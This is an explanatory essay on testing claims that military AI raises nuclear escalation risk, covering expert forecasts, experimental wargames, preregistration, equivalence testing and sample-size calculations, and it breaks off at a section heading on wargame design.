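# How to Test Claims That Military AI Raises the Risk of Nuclear Escalation

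## What is claimed, and what the evidence is now

Nine states have nuclear weapons: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All nine are modernising their nuclear forces and investing in military artificial intelligence (AI), according to *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (June 2025), by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Many analysts expect the combination to make crises between these states more dangerous. They fear that a conflict will escalate, meaning that it will grow in intensity or scope, and above all that it will cross the nuclear threshold, the point at which a state first uses a nuclear weapon. Other analysts think that some uses of AI would make a crisis safer. No war between nuclear-armed states has involved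 the use of nuclear weapons, so neither group can point to a case that settles the matter.

### Nuclear command and control, and where AI could enter

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state orders and carries out the use of its nuclear weapons, or withholds them. Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lists its five usual functions in an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026): monitoring the situation, making decisions, planning, managing the forces and directing them. In the United States, infrared sensors and radars watch for missile launches, the president alone can order a nuclear strike, and the order travels to the crews by landline or radio. China may require a collective body to authorise use. Russia and the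 United States keep missiles ready to fire within minutes, so that they can launch on warning of an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime.

AI could be used at several points in this system. In early warning, software could combine sensor readings with records of past launches and intelligence about an adversary's readiness. AI could also serve as a decision aid, which gives people assessments or recommendations but does not act itself. American presidents already have a paper forerunner, a binder of reference material known as the Black Book. Long imagines the binder gradually becoming software: first the same pages on a tablet, then pages linked to databases, then a program that predicts what information the president wants, and finally one that recommends courses of action. He thinks each step could be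 reasonable but is probably riskier than the one before.

Autonomous systems are vehicles or weapons that, once activated, select some of their own actions without further human orders. Most of those under discussion carry conventional weapons, but they are relevant to nuclear risk because conventional and nuclear forces share equipment. American early-warning satellites detect both conventional and nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander launcher can fire missiles with conventional or nuclear warheads.

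The Soviet Union built a semi-automated system, Perimetr, that, once activated, would enable a nuclear launch without further action by the leadership if certain conditions held. Governments have since moved away from automating launch, at least in public. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that the US Department of Defense is giving AI in nuclear operations lower priority than AI for planning, intelligence analysis, other operations and office work. Few serious writers expect a machine to have its own authority to launch. The claims that follow therefore mostly concern AI used for advice and in conventional weapons.

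### Four claims and an opposing one

Chernavskikh and Palayer at SIPRI argue that if AI speeds up fighting and the analysis behind it, leaders may feel pressed to respond just as quickly, which would make them more likely to misread events and overreact. The danger would be greatest where missiles are kept ready to launch on warning. A panellist at a Federation of American Scientists roundtable in February 2026 made a related point, saying that delay can calm a crisis because diplomacy through human channels is slow and comparatively restrained.

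*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent case of extreme time pressure. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles, which have AI-based guidance, at Pakistan, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the country had had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Pakistan had so little time because the missile was fast and the distance short. Older guidance would not have given it more time, so the case illustrates the pressure but does not show that AI caused it.

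Su and colleagues also make the claim about excessive trust, that officials who keep the final say may gradually come to mistake a machine's suggestion for their own judgement. This is usually called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, cites precedents from conventional air defence in 2003, when the American Patriot system shot down several friendly aircraft although human operators were in the loop. She also describes the best-known counterexample. In September 1983 a new Soviet warning system reported five American missiles in flight. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought five an unlikely number for an attack, distrusted the untested system and did not report an attack. The system had mistaken sunlight passing through clouds for missiles. Petrov's case shows that a person can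 overrule a machine under pressure, but a single case can't show how often people do.

Another worry is that states will misread what autonomous systems do, or blame the wrong party for it. If an uncrewed vessel rams a warship, the warship's government has to guess whether a commander ordered the collision, the software failed or an outsider took control. The extreme version is catalytic escalation, in which a third party's act sets off escalation between two states, whether intentionally or not. Johnson (2021), in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, revives this Cold War idea, which many had considered unworkable. He argues that digital technology is making deliberate provocation a plausible alternative to acquiring a bomb for non-state groups and other third parties. His shorter version, the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy,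 and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, opens with an episode from 2016. A website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack, and Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry then debunked the report. The episode shows that a false story can prompt a minister to invoke nuclear weapons, but it did not require AI, and a denial was available in the same public exchange.

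The last of the four claims is that AI could make nuclear forces easier to destroy. A nuclear-armed state deters attack by being able to strike back. If AI helps an adversary find and hit its mobile launchers, submarines or command posts, that state may decide in a crisis to use its weapons before it loses them. Chernavskikh and Palayer at SIPRI set out this reasoning, but they expect large, diverse arsenals to remain fairly secure in the near term because destroying hardened and scattered forces still takes a great many weapons. Smaller arsenals, such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan, may in their view become more vulnerable.

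The war in Ukraine is the closest there is to a test of this claim. Su and colleagues report that AI-guided Ukrainian drones damaged Russian early-warning radars, early-warning aircraft and strategic bombers in 2024 and 2025. Russia revised its nuclear doctrine in November 2024, explicitly including drones among the aerospace attacks that might justify nuclear use, but it did not use a nuclear weapon. This is only weak evidence against the claim, because the claim predicts danger when a state's arsenal is small, and Russia's is large.

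Messmer argues that AI in an early-warning system could instead give leaders longer to decide and de-escalate, by recognising patterns faster than a human analyst. Long adds that the processing of American warning data is already highly automated, so AI would probably add only a modest risk of false alarms, but he gives no error rates for the current system or for one with AI. Messmer is more worried about false alarms, because so few nuclear crises have happened that a model would have to learn from other data and might misread a real crisis.

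The two camps agree that AI adds speed but disagree about who gains from it. A leader's time to decide is roughly the missile's flight time, minus the time it takes to recognise the attack and to get the order to the crews. AI in warning systems speeds up recognition, which leaves more time to decide. AI in an adversary's weapons may delay recognition, and a leader who expects a fast opponent may choose not to use the time that remains. None of these writers has measured these times, so it is unclear whether the net effect is more or less time for decisions.

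### What the present evidence can establish

Nearly everything above is scenario analysis, in which the writer lays out a chain of events and argues that each step is plausible. In one of SIPRI's examples, a state uses AI to mount a cyberattack on a satellite that serves both conventional and nuclear forces, and the victim responds as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack. Scenario analysis can establish that such a chain is possible and what conditions it requires, but not how often states would follow it. A detailed chain also tends to seem more likely than a simple one, even though each added step lowers the probability of the whole.

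Expert opinion can establish what informed people believe and where they agree. More than 60 people from government, industry, universities and research institutes attended the Federation of American Scientists roundtable. They broadly agreed that AI in weapons research may be less risky and that AI in decision support could be extremely risky. They reached no common view on whether AI will make the nuclear domain safer or more dangerous overall. Even when such a group agrees, its members have read the same literature and know the same few crises, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than the same number of independent observations.

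Forecasts are opinions expressed as numbers, but they can influence policy. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, US intelligence in autumn 2022 saw a 50 per cent chance that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine encircled its troops in Kherson, and that fear apparently prompted a campaign of warnings to Moscow. Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* identifies a bias in such estimates, which ratchet upwards each time a leader repeats a threat, even in the same words, and leave out private efforts to reduce tensions that outsiders never see.

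Games are the only current source of evidence in which participants have to act. Experimental wargames with human players, and simulations in which language models play the leaders, can show whether a feature such as a decision aid changes choices inside the game, but not whether real leaders would choose the same way.

### How far informed people disagree

In *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025) set out to measure the disagreement. They ran three one-day workshops in 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington. The first covered crises between the United States and North Korea, the second crises with Russia, and the third crises with China. Thirty-six people completed the exercise, including expert forecasters, nuclear policy specialists, country specialists and a few psychologists. Participants in each workshop considered four scenarios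 set in 2029, each beginning with 25 deaths.

The participants worked with a ladder of six thresholds, numbered from 0:

- 0: the opening crisis
- 1: 100 additional deaths
- 2: an alert of the adversary's nuclear forces
- 3: nuclear use by the adversary in the region
- 4: nuclear use by the United States
- 5: nuclear use by the adversary against a US state

For each rung, they wrote down the probability that a crisis that had reached it would go on to the next. They could also add probabilities for jumps over several rungs. They discussed their reasons with one another but kept their numbers private so that nobody would anchor on a colleague's figure.

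If a crisis climbs one rung at a time, the chance that it reaches the top is the product of five conditional probabilities:

P(top) = p(0→1) × p(1→2) × p(2→3) × p(3→4) × p(4→5)

Moderate differences at each step become enormous when the probabilities of all five steps are multiplied. A person who puts 10 per cent on every step arrives at 1 in 100,000, while a person who puts 1 per cent on every step arrives at 1 in 10 billion. In one of the China scenarios, the estimates differed by twenty orders of magnitude. One participant's figures implied about a 1 in 11 chance of all-out war, and another's implied about 1 in 10^21.

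Some of that gap comes from multiplying probabilities across several steps, and participants who gave the smallest figures presumably all meant "never". But estimates for any nuclear use, which takes fewer steps, also spanned many orders of magnitude. Participants' type of expertise made no difference to how likely they thought escalation was. They also disagreed about how an all-out war would come about. Assuming one occurred, they gave the path they thought most likely, out of sixteen, an average probability of 0.70 to 0.75. But in every scenario, participants as a group chose between five and eight different paths as the most likely.

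Kwong and colleagues had hoped to learn whether some types of crisis are more dangerous than others, but the estimates varied far too widely to show this. The researchers regret having given each workshop a different pair of countries. Their scenarios also did not vary the presence of AI. Even if AI doubled the risk of nuclear use, the change would be too small to detect when estimates disagree this much.

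Asking the same people to estimate the risk with and without AI would remove much of the variation between people from the comparison. Such a study could use the scenarios in the Carnegie Endowment's *Nuclear Escalation Workshop* (2025), which anyone may modify for noncommercial use. Hu, Kamel and Story (2026) used similar conditional forecasts in *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* to study a cause other than AI. Their experts put the chance of a US-Chinese nuclear exchange by 2030 at 1.3 per cent, rising to 3.4 per cent if the United States deploys nuclear weapons in the region and falling to 1.1 per cent if it does not. The difference of 2.3 percentage points is the effect the experts believe deployment would have, which may or may not be close to the real effect. Kwong and colleagues would also object to the decimals, because they warn that two significant figures make escalation look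 better understood than it is.

### Why nobody can test the claims directly

States have used nuclear weapons in only one conflict, the Second World War, when only one side had them. No crisis since then has crossed the nuclear threshold, and Kwong and colleagues find only a handful in which use was even remotely plausible. The obvious test, comparing how often crises crossed that threshold when states had AI and when they did not, therefore has no cases to count.

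A run of crises without nuclear use is limited evidence that the risk is low. If ten serious crises had each carried a 26 per cent chance of nuclear use, there would still have been about a one in twenty chance that all ten ended without it. Detecting a change in the risk is harder still. If AI raised the risk per crisis from 1 to 2 per cent, a study with the usual statistical standards (a 5 per cent chance of a false positive and an 80 per cent chance of finding a real difference) would need around 2,300 crises with AI and as many without it.

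Secrecy also makes these claims harder to test. Su and colleagues describe nuclear command systems as opaque and very different from state to state, so an outsider often could not tell which crises involved AI. The states that automate first may also be the ones already in most danger. Pakistan has only seconds to assess an incoming missile, which gives it a strong incentive to automate. AI would then be correlated with nuclear risk even if it added none. The systems also keep changing, so a finding about one year's software may not hold for its replacement.

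That leaves indirect evidence. Researchers could run experimental wargames with human players, then repeat them in other countries and with practising decision-makers. They could also run language-model simulations and conduct experiments inside government exercises. Finally, they could search archives for past decisions to automate warning systems, and keep registers of encounters between one state's autonomous or uncrewed systems and another's forces.

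## Stating a claim so that it can fail

"AI raises escalation risk" is too vague for any of these methods to test. It doesn't specify which AI, compared with what, or how much more escalation would count, so its defenders can fit almost any result to it afterwards. *Experiences with SIGNAL* (Whetzel, Fabian and Lakkaraju, 2021), an account of an online nuclear wargame, sets out a nine-step procedure for experimental wargames, which researchers run many times while changing one feature at random. To make a claim testable, the researchers write down a falsifiable hypothesis, what they will vary and what they will measure before anyone builds a prototype.

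To make a claim about military AI and nuclear escalation testable, researchers need to specify the AI function, what it is being compared with, the decision-maker, the outcome, the conditions, and the result that would count against the claim.

### From a scenario to a hypothesis

Johnson's catalytic scenarios make good practice material because they contain so many steps. In one he wrote for the Modern War Institute, a third party floods social media with false satellite images of a state's mobile missile launchers. The rival state cannot check the images, comes under pressure from its generals and strikes first. A variant in which the third party deceives a machine instead of people is easier to turn into an experiment.

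Suppose two nuclear-armed states, Blue and Red, dispute a strait. A militant group feeds false position data to one of Blue's uncrewed patrol vessels, which rams a Red coastguard ship and kills four sailors. The fear is that Red will blame Blue's government and hit back, and that the fighting will end with one of them using nuclear weapons.

The AI function here is navigation without human orders. A finding about navigation would not apply to software that advises a president, since people may forgive a collision caused by a machine and still trust a machine's warning.

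The choice of control condition determines how to interpret a difference in results. In the treatment condition the vessel steers itself, while in the control condition Blue sailors ashore steer it remotely and the militants deceive them with the same false data. A crewed warship would make a poor control, because it would change both the steering and the number of Blue sailors at risk. Older autopilot software would be a sensible control for a different claim, that new software is worse than old. Both briefings also need to give Blue the same military strength, because players may otherwise assume that Blue is stronger when it has self-steering vessels.

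Testing whether AI is inherently escalatory requires a comparison with a condition without AI. *Algorithmic Stability* describes a crisis game that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, ran in 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. The researchers randomly assigned players to one of two intelligence estimates. Some knew how far their rival had adopted AI, while the others knew that the rival had AI but not how it used it. Since the rival had AI in both conditions, the game can only be used to test the effect of uncertainty about that AI. CSIS nevertheless presents the lack of a difference in the players' early responses as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. The researchers do list a condition without AI among the improvements they want.

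The decision-makers in the example are Red's leader and cabinet. Testing the vessel's operators would show whether they notice the deception, which is a different claim.

The claim needs a specific outcome, because "escalation" covers both a warning shot and a nuclear strike. In the collision game, researchers would record whom Red blames, whether Red uses armed force against Blue, and whether Red uses a nuclear weapon. If teams pick their actions from a fixed list, nobody has to interpret a vague plan after the game.

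Johnson names several conditions that would make a catalytic crisis worse: nuclear forces on high alert, very little time to decide, compromised communications, and launch authority that leaders have delegated to commanders. He also allows that software might expose the fake data, or that the accused state might reassure its rival through a back channel. A game has to set all of these conditions. If Red has one hour, a working hotline and no forces on alert, and does not escalate, a defender of the claim will say that the danger only arises on high alert. That may be true, but it is a separate hypothesis that needs its own test.

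The remaining choice is the result that would count against the claim. It is not obvious that self-steering makes retaliation more likely. A vessel with no human at the controls gives Red an innocent explanation, a software fault, and Red may seize on it to avoid a war. The hypothesis could then read as follows:

*When a deceived Blue vessel kills four Red sailors, and Red has one hour and a working hotline, teams playing Red's cabinet will use armed force against Blue at least 10 percentage points more often if the vessel steered itself than if Blue sailors steered it remotely.*

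If the true difference is smaller than 10 points, or is in the opposite direction, the claim is wrong for this system and these conditions.

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, tested a popular theory about cyberattacks on nuclear command and control in a way that allowed it to fail. Many scholars expect a state that discovers a vulnerability in its own system to fear losing its weapons and therefore to use them early. If so, the researchers wrote, teams with such a vulnerability should be the most likely to use nuclear weapons, put them on alert or delegate the authority to launch. They also wrote down what two rival theories predicted. In the more intense of their two scenarios, no team with only the vulnerability used a nuclear weapon, while 21 per cent of teams with only a cyber weapon against the enemy's system did. The researchers had deliberately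 made both the weapon and the vulnerability severe, so it is hard to blame the failed prediction on too mild a threat.

### Splitting the chain into links

The hypothesis above stops at armed force, while the fear behind it is nuclear war. To connect the two, the catalytic story has to become a product of separate probabilities, much like the ladder of thresholds in the Carnegie workshops:

P(nuclear use by this path) = f × m × r × n

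- f is the chance that a third party succeeds in causing such an incident in a given period.
- m is the chance of misattribution, that Red concludes Blue's government ordered the collision.
- r is the chance that Red retaliates, given misattribution.
- n is the chance of nuclear use by either side, given retaliation.

Misattribution is the easiest of these to test. Researchers can give teams the same ambiguous evidence, vary only who steered the vessel, and ask the teams whom they blame. Teams should be able to question Blue over the hotline, because Johnson himself thinks reassurance is possible and a game without that option would rule it out.

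A second experiment is the better way to test how often teams retaliate after wrongly blaming Blue. In it, randomly chosen teams receive a briefing that says "your intelligence service concludes that Blue's government ordered the collision." Comparing retaliation across conditions only among teams that blamed Blue on their own would undo the random assignment, because those teams may have been more hostile to begin with, and self-steering may change which kinds of team blame Blue.

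Evidence on the probability of nuclear use given retaliation is weak. Researchers can let a game continue and count nuclear strikes, and Schneider and colleagues did observe some. But a strike in a game kills nobody, and researchers have no real cases to check how much that affects players' decisions. These games cannot measure the frequency of incidents, f, which depends on the security of the vessels and the skill and intentions of the attackers.

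Suppose the experiments support the claim. Red blames Blue in 60 per cent of games when the vessel steered itself and in 40 per cent when people steered it, and misattribution leads to retaliation half the time in both conditions. Then 30 per cent of incidents lead to mistaken retaliation with self-steering and 20 per cent without it. If one retaliation in a hundred ends in nuclear use, self-steering raises the risk from 2 to 3 per thousand incidents. If one in 100,000 does, it raises the risk from 2 to 3 per million. The experiments would fit either rate of nuclear use equally well, and the experts in the Carnegie workshops disagreed by far more than a factor of a thousand about chains of events like this.

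The experiments establish the ratio, a 50% higher risk, only if self-steering leaves f and n unchanged, which it may not. Red might retaliate for a robot's collision by sinking another robot, which would kill no one and may be less likely to lead to further escalation. Self-steering vessels might also be easier to deceive, which would make incidents more frequent.

### Preregistration

A well-built hypothesis loses much of its value if researchers can adjust it after seeing the results. Preregistration is meant to prevent this by having researchers file a dated record of their hypotheses, measures and planned analysis before they see the data.

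The record for the collision game would contain the hypothesis, both briefings, the rules on who may play and the method of assigning teams to conditions. It would include a definition of retaliation precise enough to determine whether borderline cases count, such as a cyberattack or the seizure of a fishing boat. It would also specify one main outcome, the statistical test, the number of games and the grounds for excluding a team.

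The record makes several kinds of self-deception harder. One is inventing the hypothesis after looking at the results. *Measuring transparency in the social sciences* describes this as circular, because the same data both suggest the idea and "test" it. Another is outcome switching, in which researchers replace their planned outcome with one that came out better, without saying so. *Designing, conducting, and reporting reproducible animal experiments* notes that readers have more trouble detecting this without a preregistration.

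The CSIS game shows why researchers should name their main outcome in advance. Its researchers compared players who knew how the rival used AI with players who did not. They compared the instruments of power each group chose, the severity of those choices, the parts of the enemy's network they targeted, their ratings of nuclear risk in two rounds, and their military response to large-scale conventional attack. Only the last comparison gave a statistically significant difference, with the players who did not know responding more aggressively. With six independent comparisons at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 per cent, even if the groups do not differ on any of them. The finding deserves a good deal of weight if the researchers had named military response as their main outcome in advance, and much less if they had not.

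Researchers can still report results they did not predict. Schneider and colleagues did not expect players to be so confident in their cyber weapons. In the more intense scenario, a little over 30 per cent of the teams without such a weapon still included one in their plans. An unplanned finding like this is a good reason to run another study, with the new hypothesis recorded before it begins.

Some statisticians think that advocates of preregistration overstate its benefits. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that preregistration is not necessary for valid statistical inference and can even harm it. The first point is right, but outsiders have few other ways to find out how many analyses a team tried. That is reason enough to preregister in a field where many readers already have a firm view on AI and nuclear weapons.

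Preregistration does not fix an unrealistic scenario or a small sample. It also does not automatically deal with auxiliary assumptions, the things that must also be true for a prediction to follow from a theory. The collision hypothesis assumes that players understood that the vessel had steered itself. If the prediction fails, a defender can say that they didn't. *The need to consider auxiliary assumptions in preregistration practices* argues that such assumptions should be preregistered too. For the collision hypothesis, researchers could plan to ask players who was steering and set a minimum share of correct answers for the game to count as a test. They can't take players' understanding for granted. Schneider and colleagues compared a virtual version of their game with a survey that used the same scenario, and 97.5 per cent of participants in the game answered the comprehension questions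 correctly, against 73 per cent in the survey.

### No effect found, or an effect shown to be small

Studies of AI and escalation often report that they found no effect. This can mean either that the researchers have good evidence that any effect is small, or that they had too few games to detect an effect of any ordinary size.

To tell these apart, researchers need to set a smallest effect of interest before the study. This is the smallest difference that would matter for the claim. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from medicine. When people with lower back pain mark their pain on a 100-millimetre line, the smallest difference that matters is 9 millimetres, because that is when patients start to feel slightly better.

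One way to justify the smallest effect that matters in the collision game is to work back from the chain of events that could lead to nuclear war. If Red retaliates in 20 per cent of control games, a rise of 10 percentage points makes retaliation half as likely again, and increases the risk of the whole path by half if the other links stay the same. Someone who fears nuclear war may fairly object that a rise of 2 points would also matter, but detecting it would take about 6,500 games in each condition. The choice of a smallest effect depends partly on a judgement about the stakes and partly on how many games researchers can run, and they should say which reason decided it.

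*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains how to test data against the smallest effect of interest. An ordinary significance test checks whether the data are hard to reconcile with a difference of zero, whereas an equivalence test checks whether they are hard to reconcile with a difference as large as that smallest effect, in either direction. If the smallest effect of interest is 10 points, researchers can calculate a 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference and check whether all of it lies between −10 and +10 points.

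In a small imaginary study of the collision game, Red retaliates in 6 of 30 control games and 7 of 30 treatment games, a difference of about 3 points with an interval from roughly −14 to +21. In a large one, Red retaliates in 80 of 400 control games and 88 of 400 treatment games, a difference of 2 points with an interval from about −3 to +7. Neither difference is statistically significant, but only the large study's interval excludes a rise of 10 points. The small study's interval includes both a doubling of retaliation and a large fall.

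The published games seem to be small. CSIS found no statistically significant difference in how its 29 players rated the risk of nuclear escalation. Even if every player counted as an independent observation, the difference would have to be about one standard deviation for a study of that size to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. That is a very large effect for a change in a briefing paper.

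*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) had more participants but a similar problem. The study asked 214 national security experts to advise an American president on a clash with Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. It varied the accuracy of a new AI weapon and the training of its crew, and reports "No Effect" for both. The experts played in 48 teams. If the researchers split them evenly, 24 teams had the accurate weapon and 24 the inaccurate one. With groups of that size, the study could reliably detect a rise from 30 to about 68 per cent in the share of teams choosing some action, but not a much smaller rise. "No effect found" is a fair summary of both studies, but neither shows that the effect of AI is small.

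### How many games a test needs

The number of games depends on how often the outcome occurs, how large a difference matters and how much error the researchers will accept. The usual standards are, in technical terms, a two-sided 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power. For two proportions, p₁ in the control condition and p₂ in the treatment condition, the number of games in each is approximately:

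n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

In this formula n stands for the number of games, not for the nuclear link in the chain. The value 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level and 0.84 from the 80 per cent power; their sum, squared, is about 7.85. To tell 10 per cent from 20 per cent:

n = 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 ≈ 196

To tell 2 per cent from 4 per cent:

n = 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.0004 ≈ 1,140

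Both cases involve a doubling, but the rarer outcome requires nearly six times as many games. The slightly different version of the formula in *Statistical primer* gives 199 and 1,141, so the choice of version hardly matters.

If the outcome is a score on a graded scale, the researchers compare averages and need 2 × 7.85 / d² games in each condition, where d is the difference between the averages, measured in standard deviations. For a difference of half a standard deviation, they need 15.7 / 0.25, or about 63 games in each condition.

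| Difference to detect | Games per condition | Games in total | People, in teams of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% against 20% | about 196 | 392 | 1,960 |
| 2% against 4% | about 1,140 | 2,280 | 11,400 |
| Half a standard deviation on a graded scale | about 63 | 126 | 630 |

Testing the collision hypothesis, which compares 20 per cent with 30 per cent, would take about 290 games per condition, a figure between those in the first two rows of the table. With teams of five, that is 2,900 people across both conditions.

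The last column is so large because a team's joint decision counts as one observation. Five people who argue for an hour and then hand in a single plan have made one decision. Writing it down five times would add no information, only the appearance of it. *Revisiting the effectiveness of cognitive‐behavioural therapy for reducing reoffending* describes the same mistake in trials that assign whole groups to a treatment: analysts who count individuals get confidence intervals that are too narrow. The standard correction divides the number of people by a design effect:

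design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the average size of a group, and ρ measures how alike its members' answers are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers') to 1 (identical). For a joint decision ρ is 1, so the design effect equals the size of the team. Schneider and colleagues had 580 players in teams of about five, so the formula gives 115 independent answers, one per team. For private questionnaires, ρ can be lower. If it were 0.5, the same 580 people would count as about 190 independent answers.

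Having people play alone would be much cheaper, but it would change the decision-maker in the hypothesis from a team to an individual. One player in the study by Schneider and colleagues wanted to use nuclear weapons and reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive". Had that player been playing alone, the study would have recorded a nuclear strike that the team never ordered.

With 115 teams, the study was large for a wargame but still small for comparing rare outcomes. The researchers split the teams among four conditions, with an average of fewer than 30 in each. In the more intense scenario, 21 per cent of teams with only the cyber weapon used nuclear weapons, compared with 11 per cent of teams with both the weapon and the vulnerability. Reliably distinguishing those rates would take about 207 teams per condition, so it would be unwise to conclude that the vulnerability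 made the weapon less dangerous.

### Outcomes short of nuclear use

These numbers give researchers a reason to measure intermediate outcomes, such as retaliation, nuclear alerts, or a score for how severe a response is. Retaliation and alerts happen more often than nuclear use, and a severity score captures differences that a yes-or-no question misses. A university can run a study that needs 63 games per condition, but probably not one that needs 1,140.

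An intermediate outcome, such as a nuclear alert, matters for nuclear risk only if it makes nuclear use more likely, and the games so far show that this link can be weak. In the milder of Schneider and colleagues' two scenarios, 33 per cent of teams put their nuclear forces on alert and none used them. In the more intense one, 81 per cent went on alert and 9 per cent used nuclear weapons, so at most about one in nine of the teams that went on alert also launched a strike. Some teams meant the alert as protection. One wrote that it would alert its forces to make them less vulnerable to a first strike, but would not start a nuclear exchange. Such an alert might even lower the risk by easing the fear of losing the weapons.

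A higher average on a graded scale doesn't always mean a higher risk of nuclear attack. CSIS asked players to rate the nuclear risk of their chosen response from 1 (no risk) to 6 (risk of a large-scale nuclear attack on civilian targets). Values 2 and 3 refer to conventional fighting, and nuclear attack begins at 4. If the standard deviation were one point, a rise in the average from 2 to 2.5 would pass the test in the last row of the table, but might mean only that players expected somewhat more conventional fighting. Researchers who use such a scale should also report how many answers reached 4 or above.

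Intermediate outcomes are still worth measuring, because counting only nuclear use inside a game can miss real dangers. Teams with only the vulnerability never used nuclear weapons, but some planned to automate launch or give lower commanders the authority to launch. One team that also had the cyber weapon ordered its commanders to retaliate if an attack on the command system succeeded, even without a nuclear attack. A game that ends when the teams hand in their plans can't show the accidents that such an order might cause over the following days.

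The link between alerts and nuclear use therefore needs its own study. Researchers could randomly assign teams to games that start with nuclear forces already on alert or to otherwise identical games without the alert, then count nuclear strikes. This would show whether alerts cause nuclear use, at least inside the game. The study would need the large samples that the intermediate outcome was supposed to avoid, because nuclear strikes are rare. Many later studies of different AI systems could then use smaller samples by relying on the same estimate of the link, but only if they use the same definition of an alert and similar crises.

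## Running preregistered wargames with human players

In 1983 the United States ran Proud Prophet, a wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. In *Play to prevent*, Rautenbach (2025) credits it with helping to turn US policy away from the idea that nuclear escalation could be controlled. But a single game can't show which of its features led to the exchange, or whether other players would have stopped sooner. Rautenbach wants researchers to study AI decision aids with experimental wargames instead.

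Three published studies show how far the method has come, although only one of them is about AI.

### Three games

SIGNAL is an online game for three players, Green, Purple and Orange. Reddie and Goldblum (2023) used it in *Evidence of the unthinkable* to test whether "tailored" nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely. These weapons have a low explosive yield or produce an electromagnetic pulse that disables infrastructure. In the control games, Green and Purple had conventional forces and high-yield nuclear weapons. In the treatment games, they also had tailored weapons. Orange never had nuclear weapons.

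The game lasted five rounds. In each round, players signalled their intentions by placing tokens on the map and laying cards face down. They then took turns, in random order, playing some of those cards, and collected income. Rivals could see from the back of a card whether it was nuclear, but not which weapon it was. Many players came from a Berkeley laboratory or the crowdworking site Amazon Mechanical Turk. The researchers analysed 209 control games and 216 treatment games, and counted a game as nuclear if anyone played a nuclear card.

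Schneider and colleagues ran most of their games in person, in countries including Norway and Thailand. Each team played the cabinet of "Our State", whose equally strong neighbour, "Other State", takes over a disputed region. In the more intense scenario, Other State then invades and mobilises its nuclear forces. Teams learned from one handout whether they could hack Other State's nuclear command system, and from another whether Other State could hack theirs. Each team chose actions from a list of 16 and described its plan in writing. The members then answered questionnaires individually.

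Having the cyber weapon changed behaviour more than having the vulnerability did. In the more intense scenario, 82 per cent of teams with only the cyber weapon used it, as did 92 per cent of teams that also had the vulnerability. Of the 43 teams that wrote that they would try to disable or destroy Other State's nuclear forces, 39 included the cyber weapon in that plan. Among players whose team had only the vulnerability, 60 per cent in the milder scenario and 48 per cent in the more intense one said the vulnerability made them more restrained about nuclear use.

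In CSIS's game, the players acted for Green State, whose ally was in a territorial dispute with nuclear-armed Purple State. They first chose three responses from a menu of 24, divided equally among diplomacy, information, military force and economic pressure. Each response was graded for severity from 1 to 6. Purple then fired missiles at the ally's bases, killing four Green advisers, and later struck Green's own satellites, early-warning radars and airfields. After each attack, the players chose a military response and a part of Purple's information network to target.

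The players who did not know how Purple used its AI responded more aggressively to the last attack. They said they were "escalating to de-escalate" to make up for what they didn't know. In the opening round, they also chose more moderately severe options than the other group (23 against 14) and fewer of the mildest (4 against 10), though average severity did not differ significantly.

### Random assignment and preregistration

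In all three studies the researchers assigned the conditions at random. Differences between conditions in Schneider and colleagues' game can therefore be read as effects of the treatment, allowing for chance. They call the game "quasi-experimental", but that label usually means researchers did not control who received the treatment.

CSIS randomly assigned individual players to groups, but each group then discussed the crisis together in its own room with a facilitator. This weakens the random assignment, because one persuasive person could move everyone's answers in a room, and the change would be mistaken for an effect of the intelligence estimate. Two exercises with two rooms each produce at most four separate conversations. If answers within a room had a correlation of 0.3, the design effect would reduce the effective sample size from 29 players to about 10.

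By contrast, *Bounded Reasoning* (2026), a study of cyber defence, reports that its 80 participants were not randomly assigned. The researchers posted two versions of the game on Mechanical Turk at the same time, and workers played whichever version they accepted. The paper acknowledges that self-selection may therefore explain differences between the groups.

None of the three wargame publications mentions a preregistration, so they are best treated as not preregistered. Schneider and colleagues give predictions for rival theories, which is a partial safeguard. Reddie and Goldblum report several versions of their analysis, including one that weakens their null result.

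### Choices that shape the result

Designers want a wargame that is realistic, engages its players and yields data they can analyse. In *Wargames as Data*, Reddie, Booth and colleagues (2023) call this a trilemma because improving one of these qualities usually weakens another.

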